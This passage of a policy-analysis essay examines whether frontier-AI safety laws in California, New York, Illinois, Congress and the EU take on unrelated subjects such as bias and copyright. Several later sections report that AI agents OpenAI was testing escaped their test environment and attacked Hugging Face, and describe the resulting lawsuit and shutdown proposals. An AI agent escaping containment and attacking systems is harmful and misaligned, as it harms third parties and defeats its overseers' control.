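Blackburn's draft was also meant to limit state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, argues that the draft was meant to overcome that resistance by combining preemption of state law with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. On this account, the draft was a clear attempt at vote trading, with catastrophic-risk provisions among several offered to win votes for preemption.

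It isn't clear how much preemption the trade would have produced. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* thought state rules on bias audits and automated decisions would probably survive, because the draft preserves "generally applicable" state laws.

After the SB 1047 veto, Wiblin asked about a "popular front" for an omnibus bill. The supporters listed in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *What They Are Saying* (2026) look a lot like one. They include Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, and the AI Policy Network, whose director praised the testing of advanced systems for strategic risks. The list also includes the Recording Industry Association of America, the Authors Guild, the Motion Picture Association and parents who lost children to online harms.

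Most of the groups praised the part of the proposal that concerned them. The record labels welcomed the rules on unlicensed training, and ParentsSOS welcomed the rules for social media. This is close to Gilbert's model of vote trading, and it is better evidence for Ball's theory of coalitions than anything in the text of SB 1047. But the supporters included conservative family groups and a Republican senator, unlike the allies Ball had in mind. Blackburn's office chose which statements to publish, so they don't show what any group would have rejected.

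The coalition has not yet produced a vote. The law firm Manatt noted in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* that Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft. By late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). We therefore don't know which parts a committee would have kept.

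### A House draft built around frontier AI

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026, is closer to what critics of frontier-safety bills have in mind, because its main subject is catastrophic risk and its sponsors attached other subjects from the start. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the frontier and cybersecurity provisions the "heart" of the 269-page draft, which also covers preemption, workforce development, free speech and international cooperation.

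The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a text dated July 22, deals only with frontier AI. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase that also appears among the definitions in the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. Two drafters are unlikely to have invented that phrase separately, so the sponsors probably took the frontier title from the larger draft. They seem to have changed their minds within weeks about combining it with other subjects.

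The shorter text still imposes demanding duties. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would license outside organizations to verify the largest developers' work. Obernolte and Trahan kept these duties and left out the other subjects, as the sponsors in Illinois did with child protection. They may have done so to get a hearing in a single committee, or to let the frontier provisions advance while the argument over preemption continued.

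### Europe's AI Act and large-scale discrimination

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on product safety and fundamental rights. The proposal regulated uses such as hiring and credit scoring but had no duties for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added such duties during negotiations. Under the final law, adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

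Negotiators added copyright and frontier duties to a law that already dealt with discrimination. As in Connecticut, the law was already broad when it gained frontier provisions. A critic can still call this accretion, since the proposal grew a great deal after publication.

The EU definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so discrimination on a large enough scale can qualify without anyone amending the law. A hiring model used by thousands of employers could in principle belong in the same risk assessment as a model that helps design a virus. American frontier-safety laws mostly avoid this problem, and under SB 53 the hiring model could not be included in such an assessment.

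Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties for general-purpose models. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Under the final code, published that July, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can still count as one if a company finds that its model poses a serious enough danger of it.

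The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers copyright and safety and security in separate chapters. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the commitments on catastrophic risks but not those on copyright. The copyright duties in the AI Act itself still applied to it.

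## Separate bills for bias, copyright and consumer protection

Europe's code covers copyright and catastrophic risk in separate chapters, while California's legislators put such subjects in separate bills. When the legislature was considering SB 1047 and SB 53, it was also considering bills on biased decisions, training data, AI-generated media and performers' digital likenesses. Many of the groups interested in those subjects pursued them through those bills. Members of Congress complained that SB 1047 neglected discrimination and other existing harms, but no request to add a bias or copyright duty to a frontier-safety bill has surfaced.

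### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047 on August 7, 2024. She objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms she considered demonstrable: misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

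Lofgren was complaining about the bill's priorities. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and didn't name a duty for Wiener to add or offer her support in return for one. A bias clause wouldn't have met her other objections, that the science of safety testing was immature and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. She said she liked two parts of the bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

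Wiener answered four days later. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he suggested that Lofgren was used to Congress, which often passes related proposals together, whereas "in Sacramento we typically consider legislative proposals one by one". He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature and noted that some companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them.

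Wiener's list of nine bills addresses only part of her complaint. Most of them dealt with deepfakes, election material or labelling AI-generated content. Only AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, was about discrimination, and it failed within weeks. None dealt with environmental damage or job losses, and Wiener didn't claim that they did.

On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, repeated the complaint in a letter to Newsom, which Roll Call (2024) quotes. They wanted him to veto SB 1047, according to Government Technology. Wiener's list of other bills had evidently not satisfied Lofgren, but the second letter also sought to stop the bill rather than broaden it.

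In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) compared the complaint that the bill leaves out other harms to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't address floods. That is a good answer if others are working on the omitted harms. It is weaker for discrimination, because the separate bill on that failed.

Opponents of regulation could also use Lofgren's complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted it when it opposed SB 1047 (CalChamber, 2024). Two years later, the chamber led the opposition to a bill on automated decisions about workers, one of the subjects supposedly left out of SB 1047. So an opponent who says a bill ignores discrimination may not want a discrimination clause.

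### What supporters asked for

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, is the best test of Ball's prediction about coalitions, because it joined the campaign for SB 1047 and had specific demands about AI. In its letter to Newsom, the union described members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). But it based its case for the bill on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

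SAG-AFTRA was pursuing its own demands in two other bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which it described as legislative priorities. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before a digital replica is used, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. Newsom signed both at the union's headquarters on September 17, while he was still considering SB 1047.

A week later, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including SAG-AFTRA's leaders, asked Governor Newsom to also sign SB 1047. They thanked him for the artists' bills and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone" (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). The same day, SAG-AFTRA joined a coalition letter supporting AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data (Transparency Coalition, 2024). The president of the National Association of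 Voice Actors co-signed a letter that listed AB 2013 and SB 1047 as two bills to sign (Ayrapetyan and Friedlander).

The National Organization for Women came closest to connecting SB 1047 with discrimination. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the catastrophic dangers experts warned of would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. She asked Newsom to sign the bill as it stood, and told The Verge she saw it as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

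These groups wrote to Newsom in September, after the legislature had passed the bill and he could only sign or veto it, so requesting a copyright clause would have been pointless. Their letters show that they were willing to support a bill without such a clause, but don't show what anyone had asked Wiener for in June.

The record for SB 53 is more useful because it includes positions taken midway through the process. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis for the July 2025 hearing lists supporters, opponents and groups that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. It has no heading for groups that would support the bill only if it was amended. SEIU California and TechEquity Action are listed simply as supporters, though both had interests well beyond catastrophic risk.

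SAG-AFTRA isn't on that list. In March 2025, it joined Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan at a press conference for AB 412, a bill it sponsored on the use of copyrighted works in AI training (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). That October, the union welcomed Newsom's signing of SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’ With New* (2025)).

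The business coalition that opposed SB 53 made the most detailed requests, all of which concerned the bill's existing subject. It wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, narrower definitions, and no new transparency report for each model. It also complained that the bill left out small companies whose models might be dangerous.

### A committee chair with her own bills

Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that reshaped both SB 1047 and SB 53. She also wrote AB 2930 on automated decisions, its successor AB 1018, and AB 412 on copyright. She had as much reason and opportunity as any legislator to add bias or copyright provisions to a frontier-safety bill.

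The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists bias and copyright infringement among the risks of frontier models that had already caused real-world harm. It also mentions AB 1018 when discussing whether there were enough qualified AI auditors. But the committee's amendments, like those it had proposed for SB 1047, dealt only with safety oversight.

This is better evidence than the absence of a letter, because the committee was considering an unrelated subject, had a member who wanted to legislate on it, and was already rewriting Wiener's bill. But it doesn't show that Bauer-Kahan thought the subjects should always be separate. She may have expected her own bill to pass, wanted credit for it, or thought that adding a bias duty would stop Wiener's from passing. We also don't know what she asked for before the amendments were agreed.

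This separation was ordinary in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee passed SB 1047 and SB 942, a bill on identifying AI-generated content, on the same day in June 2024, according to its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). Its July 2025 agenda listed SB 53 fourth, after SB 7 on automated employment decisions and SB 52 on rent-setting algorithms.

### What happened to California's separate bills

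The separate bills had mixed results.

| Subject | Bill and year introduced | Main requirement | Outcome or last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AB 2930 (2024) | Impact assessments for automated decision tools | Failed without a final Senate vote |
| Discrimination | AB 1018 (2025) | Testing, notices and appeals for automated decisions | Passed the Assembly; carried over to 2026 |
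| Employment decisions | SB 7 (2025) | Limits on employers' automated decisions | Vetoed |
| Employment decisions | SB 947 (2026) | Narrower version of SB 7 | Passed the Senate; in Assembly committees in June 2026 |
| Training data | AB 2013 (2024) | Public summary of the data used to train a system | Law |
| Copyright | AB 412 (2025) | Disclosure to copyright owners about training | Passed the Assembly; carried over to 2026 |
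| Content disclosure | SB 942 (2024) | Detection tools and markings for AI-generated media | Law |
| Companion chatbots | SB 243 (2025) | Notices to users and suicide-prevention protocols | Law |

Bills that required companies to disclose something did better than bills that regulated decisions about people. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A novelist can learn from this summary that a company trained on copyrighted books, but may not learn whether hers were among them. AB 412 would have helped individual copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. Creators were still pressing for that kind of information at the end of 2025, according to Politico.

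The discrimination bills did worst. Legislators narrowed AB 2930 to employment in August 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. AB 1018 stalled in September 2025, the same month legislators passed SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. The state labour federation then sponsored SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It would also bar them from using such a system to infer a worker's protected status, according to the Assembly Labor and Employment Committee (2026). The bill passed the Senate 29 to 9 and its first Assembly committee 5 to 1.

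Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank its workers' productivity and dismisses the lowest tenth each quarter. SB 947 would bar the warehouse from dismissing anyone based on the ranking alone. SB 53 does not apply, even if the software runs on a frontier model, because a wrongful dismissal is not a catastrophe and the warehouse is not the model's developer.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois also had separate bills in May 2026. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) describes an eight-bill package that grew partly out of nearly 11 hours of hearings on dozens of proposals.

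| Bill | Subject | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Frontier-model safety | Unanimous |
| SB 316 | Self-harm and companion chatbots | Unanimous |
| SB 317 | Telling customers that they are talking to a machine | Unanimous |
| SB 318 | Ticket-buying bots | Unanimous |
| SB 340 | Sale and use of personal data | Along party lines |
| SB 343 | Rent-setting software | Along party lines |
| SB 415 | Facial recognition in schools | Unanimous |
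| SB 416 | AI in classrooms | Unanimous |

The votes suggest a practical reason for keeping the subjects in separate bills. SB 340, which would ban the sale of personal data to influence decisions about loans, jobs or insurance, is the closest of the eight to a discrimination bill. Adding it to SB 315 would probably have lost Republican votes for a frontier-safety measure that no one on the committee opposed.

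The package had no copyright bill and no general bill on algorithmic discrimination. Illinois had already passed HB 3773, a 2024 law that bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, so supporters of such a rule had less reason to look for another bill.

The eight bills weren't perfectly separated by subject. For a day, SB 315, the frontier bill, included a clause barring local rules on AI disclosures to consumers, even though SB 317 covered almost the same subject and was the obvious place for a single statewide rule on customer-service chatbots.

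New York also passed separate laws. Its 2025 budget legislation included rules for companion chatbots and required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Hochul signed two more laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before she signed RAISE. One requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers, and the other covers the likenesses of dead performers. SAG-AFTRA supported both. Senator Gounardes sponsored RAISE as well as separate bills on training data and on marking AI-generated media.

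New York's actors, like California's, could therefore take their demands elsewhere. No letter has surfaced in which SAG-AFTRA, a labour federation or a civil-rights group asked for a provision on its own subject in RAISE. A separate AI law can also begin as part of a broader bill. New York put its chatbot rules in a budget package, which legislators have to pass, rather than in a contested bill on frontier models.

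### Whether separate bills relieve pressure

One explanation for this record is that separate bills reduce the pressure to add other provisions to the frontier bill. An actor who can get a law on digital replicas has little reason to bargain for a replica clause in SB 1047. The sponsor can also tell anyone who raises such an issue that a colleague is already working on it, as Wiener told Lofgren.

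If this explanation is right, a group whose own bill fails should be more likely to seek a place in the next frontier bill. Instead, failed bills seem to have led mainly to new attempts at the same bill. After AB 2930 failed in August 2024, Bauer-Kahan returned with AB 1018, even though SB 53 was open to major changes the following summer. After Newsom vetoed SB 7, labour groups returned with SB 947.

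This partly supports the explanation. A separate bill may reduce the pressure to add provisions to a frontier safety bill even if it hasn't passed, as long as its supporters think it has a chance. But the same pattern would appear if they had never wanted their provisions in a frontier safety bill. Bias bills usually regulate employers and others who use AI, so their supporters would have gained little from attaching them to a bill about a few developers.

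Other states show that a separate bill on a subject does not always keep that subject out of other bills. Connecticut legislators put social media rules into SB 5, and Illinois sponsors put chatbot rules into their combined drafts, even though each state had a separate bill on the subject. Both cases suggest that separate bills work best where sponsors also want to keep their own bills narrow, though neither is clearly a case of a narrow frontier bill taking on another subject.

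Legislators may also have traded votes across these bills, but there is no direct evidence of such a trade in California.

I think the relief explanation is probably right for actors in 2024, because their own two bills passed and they publicly treated SB 1047 as a separate matter. It is less convincing for civil-rights groups, whose main bills failed two years in a row. For them, the difference in who would have the duties seems at least as important.

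### The combined burden

Critics can reply that developers have to obey every law, regardless of which bill it came from. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom signed five AI bills in one week of September 2024 and had 38 more awaiting his decision. Wiener counted more than 50 AI bills at the start of that session and about 30 still under consideration in August.

In California, a company that trains a frontier model, has annual revenue above $500 million, and sells both a companion chatbot and a popular image generator has duties under four separate laws. It must publish and follow a safety framework under SB 53, summarize its training data under AB 2013, provide a way to detect its generated images under SB 942, and maintain a suicide-prevention protocol under SB 243. Moving all four duties into one statute would not by itself reduce the cost of compliance. Separate laws could even cost more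 to comply with if each has its own definitions, deadlines and agency.

The critics are right that keeping SB 53 narrow did not keep this company's total obligations narrow. But most AI companies are not in its position. A start-up that rents a model and sells a companion chatbot has to follow SB 243 but has no duties under SB 53. An employer that buys hiring software has no duties under either law. A carefully drafted omnibus bill could preserve these distinctions, but separate bills make them easier to see and to keep.

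Separate bills also let the governor reject one duty without losing the others. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 but vetoed SB 7 and AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. If legislators had combined all four, he would have had to sign or veto the whole package. It isn't obvious whether that would have left companies with more duties or fewer. He might have signed the package to save SB 53, or vetoed it to stop SB 7, leaving California without a frontier-safety law that year.

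The combined burden is a reasonable argument for simpler or more consistent AI laws, but it is not evidence of accretion.

### Why silence proves little

Letters and support lists, like bill texts, can omit demands that sponsors refused in private. A group whose demand was refused may still support the bill and appear only as a name on a list.

Public hearings don't fill this gap. When the Assembly committee heard SB 1047 in June 2024, each side could bring two witnesses for two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee used the same limits for the September 2025 hearing on SB 53. A civil-rights group that supported the bill but wanted a bias audit could have explained this only as one of the supporters' two witnesses.

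Opponents' requests are easier to find because opponents gain from making them public. The business coalition could offer to drop its opposition to SB 53 in return for changes, so it had reason to describe those changes in detail. A supporter who publicly attached conditions would have risked weakening the bill just before a vote. The public record therefore probably contains more requests for cuts than for additions, even if both were equally common in private.

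The lack of a public trace is only weak evidence that no group privately asked for a bias or copyright clause. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that at least one group did, and that such a request would leave a public trace 30 percent of the time. Finding no trace would lower the chance only to about 41 percent (0.35 divided by 0.85). The starting figures are invented, and the chance would fall much further if requests usually left a trace.

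The evidence is stronger on whether such a request succeeded than on whether anyone made one, because a successful request would appear in the bill. Private papers or interviews with Wiener, Gounardes and their staff might still show that they turned down several. That would support Ball's view of what coalition partners want, but it would also show that sponsors could refuse them and keep enough votes to pass a bill.

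## Whether scope can grow through rules and enforcement

A sponsor who keeps a bias clause out of a bill can't control how officials later use the law. Some critics therefore predict that regulators or attorneys general will apply frontier-safety laws to other harms, even if the text stays narrow. No such case has surfaced, but only California's law, of the three main state laws, has been in force. When California officials wanted to do more about AI companies in 2026, they sued under general state laws or proposed new legislation.

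### Why a regulator might look for more to do

Dean Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen both warned that if California created an AI regulator, it would look for things to regulate. In Ball's version, the regulator's staff only regulate advanced models. If the disasters they watch for never happen, they still have to justify their jobs, and other groups will bring them complaints. In his example, teachers' unions ask whether the models used in schools are biased or meet state curriculum standards. Almost any complaint about AI could involve a frontier model, because these models are general-purpose.

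One of Ball's readers compared this to California's environmental review law, which people have used to argue that noise from students is pollution. The comparison is weaker for a law with a numerical threshold, such as 50 deaths, because a biased lesson plan can't cause that much harm, while noise at any volume can affect the environment.

Ball's argument also assumes that officials will have time to spare, and they had little in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

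Ball also thought the industry was likely to capture SB 1047's planned Frontier Model Division, because fees on developers would have paid for its staff. A captured regulator would probably do less than the law allows, rather than more. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of administering their laws.

He preferred to leave narrow interventions to the attorney general and other law enforcement. SB 53 is close to that design because it created no new regulator and the attorney general enforces it.

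### The misinformation example

In the debate over SB 1047's final text, one critic imagined Newsom seeing a picture on X made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, deciding that it threatened democracy, and telling the attorney general to shut Grok down. In this scenario, the attorney general objects that SB 1047 covers only catastrophic harm, and Newsom replies that nothing could be more catastrophic.

The critic's best support in the text was the open-ended category that ends the bill's definition of critical harm. But a misleading picture of a candidate would almost certainly be less severe than the other harms in that definition. The state would also have had to show that Grok materially enabled the harm and that xAI had not taken reasonable care. A supporter of the bill replied that Newsom would have a better chance if he declared an emergency.

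The critic then made a weaker prediction, that official guidance on best practices would eventually cover misinformation and that companies would censor their models in response. This is more plausible, because officials can issue guidance without persuading a judge, and four of the nine seats on SB 1047's board had no required expertise. But the guidance would not have been binding, so a company could have ignored a passage on misinformation without breaking the law. Newsom vetoed the bill, so we can't check the prediction.

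The example is even less likely under SB 53, which has no open-ended category. But SB 53 does require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so if a company put a promise about election misinformation in its framework, an attorney general might try to enforce it. The company could respond that the framework's legal purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. It could also avoid the dispute by making the promise in another document.

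### What attorneys general can do without a frontier law

An attorney general who wants to sue a company because its chatbot spreads falsehoods has better tools than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any illegal or fraudulent business practice, and it has no casualty threshold or minimum model size. A case about what a chatbot said might still fail on free-speech grounds, but reading SB 53 more broadly would not remove that obstacle.

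Other states have already used general laws this way. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive for deceptive practices, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's risks from the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November 2026, at least eight states were suing the company over harms such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

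California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, is the most informative case because it concerns a frontier developer's loss of control over its models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute on its title page. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

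The suit asks for more than SB 53 requires. SB 53 lets each company choose its own precautions, while Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If money were his main aim and SB 53 clearly applied, it would be the more attractive law to use.

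Bonta used a consumer law against a frontier-safety failure, the reverse of critics' expectation that officials would apply a frontier-safety law to ordinary consumer harms. If he wins, AI companies could face broad safety duties that no legislature wrote for them. That would support a general fear of aggressive enforcement, but repealing SB 53 would not prevent enforcement under a consumer law.

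Critics could still argue that a frontier law helps officials bring other cases by giving them more information about companies, and it may eventually do so. In this investigation, however, Bonta used subpoenas. He complained that OpenAI had answered them with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

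### Powers delegated by the three laws

The risk of expansion depends partly on what officials can change without the legislature.

| Law | Officials in charge | What they can decide alone | What needs a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; Department of Technology | How companies submit incident reports; whether federal reporting rules can substitute for the state's | Definitions, thresholds and new duties; the Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
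| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Rules under the law; whether to accept a developer's schedule for risk summaries | The definition of catastrophic risk, the list of framework topics and the maximum fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State emergency-management agency | Administrative matters, such as how it handles reports | The definition of catastrophic risk and the duties built on it |

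California delegated the least authority. Legislators dropped the Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers, so officials have to ask the legislature for any change to the definitions.

New York's office has the most room to expand its scope, because it can make rules and belongs to a department used to protecting the customers of banks and insurers. But if it adopted a rule requiring developers to include bias test results in their summaries of catastrophic risk, a developer could sue, arguing that the statute authorizes summaries of catastrophic risk and that a biased loan decision isn't a catastrophic risk. The developer would have a strong case, because an agency can't use a rule to rewrite the definition in its own statute.

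An informal request would be harder to resist. The same office could ask about bias in a meeting or on an optional form, and a developer that needs the office's agreement to its reporting schedule might answer just to stay on good terms. This is the most realistic version of Ball's argument, but also the hardest to test, because no statute or published rule would change and outsiders might never learn that the office had asked.

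The laws also have a very short track record. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws do not start until January 2027. No proposed rule extending any of these laws to bias, copyright or consumer protection has surfaced, nor has any penalty under SB 53. But Ball was describing a gradual process, so less than a year of experience in one state fits both his view and his opponents'. New York's first rules will be much better evidence.

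### California's new system for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws about the people who audit AI systems. They are the closest thing to an expansion of SB 53 that California has enacted, but neither adds a duty for frontier developers.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" unless they are registered with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not check their own earlier work.

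SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry. An auditor that proves its expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organization, a status the state can suspend or terminate. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But if someone sues a company over harm from its model, SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

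The registry's definition refers to state law in general, so it isn't limited to frontier safety. Another 2026 law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Auditors doing this work would apparently need the same registration as those who check whether frontier developers have followed their safety frameworks.

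California has therefore built one system of assessors that can serve laws on several subjects. The duties fall on auditors, and frontier developers still don't have to test for bias. The system also began as two separate bills, one by Senator Jerry McNerney and one by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rather than as amendments to SB 53. Critics could still call it a step towards a general AI regulator, since the Government Operations Agency will oversee auditors working on very different harms.

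The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills for a different reason. It argued that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards had settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

### Stricter rules on the same subject

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom set deadlines for implementing them without going back to the legislature. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to set up the registry and begin registering auditors by December 1, 2027, more than a year before registration becomes compulsory. But for new duties on developers, the order only asked for recommendations on amending state law to place verifiers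 inside AI labs, require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and make companies report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents.

The last request is good evidence that officials read SB 53 narrowly. Newsom wanted its definition of a critical safety incident to cover events that companies had recently reported, such as the summer's cyberattacks. He asked how to amend the definition rather than urging the Office of Emergency Services to interpret it broadly, even though these incidents were much closer to the law's purpose than misinformation or bias would be.

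Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. The table compares some of them with current law, using the summary in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Matter | SB 53 now | Recommendation | Type of provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | State sets baseline standards | Catastrophic-risk duty |
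| Outside verification | Not required | Required, with licensed verifiers | Supporting |
| Critical incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours | Supporting |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Also contractors and former employees | Supporting |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | State can order one | Catastrophic-risk duty |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | State can set limits | Catastrophic-risk duty |
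| CalCompute | Planning only | Funded by a surcharge on auditors' fees | Adjacent public programme |

None of these proposals concerns bias, copyright or consumer protection, but several are very strict. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. The new proposal would also let officials order a shutdown when there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and developers could ask a court to block the order.

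Ball and Cowen could fairly cite this as evidence that regulation grows. Outside verification was voluntary in September, and by November the state agency responsible for the verifiers was recommending that it become compulsory. The agency wrote the report in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. If the legislature agreed, both would have more work, and the Office would investigate after every shutdown.

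But Newsom had ordered the report after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, so the agencies weren't creating work for themselves without a reason. They also recommended more control over the risk that SB 53 already covers, which doesn't support the claim that catastrophic-risk laws turn into laws on other subjects. An AI company may not care much about this distinction, because a stricter safety law can cost it more than an added disclosure to consumers.

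The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7. Gilbert's account of riders suggests that legislators would be tempted to attach unrelated measures to a popular bill with so little time for debate, so any amendments to Newsom's bill will be worth checking for them.
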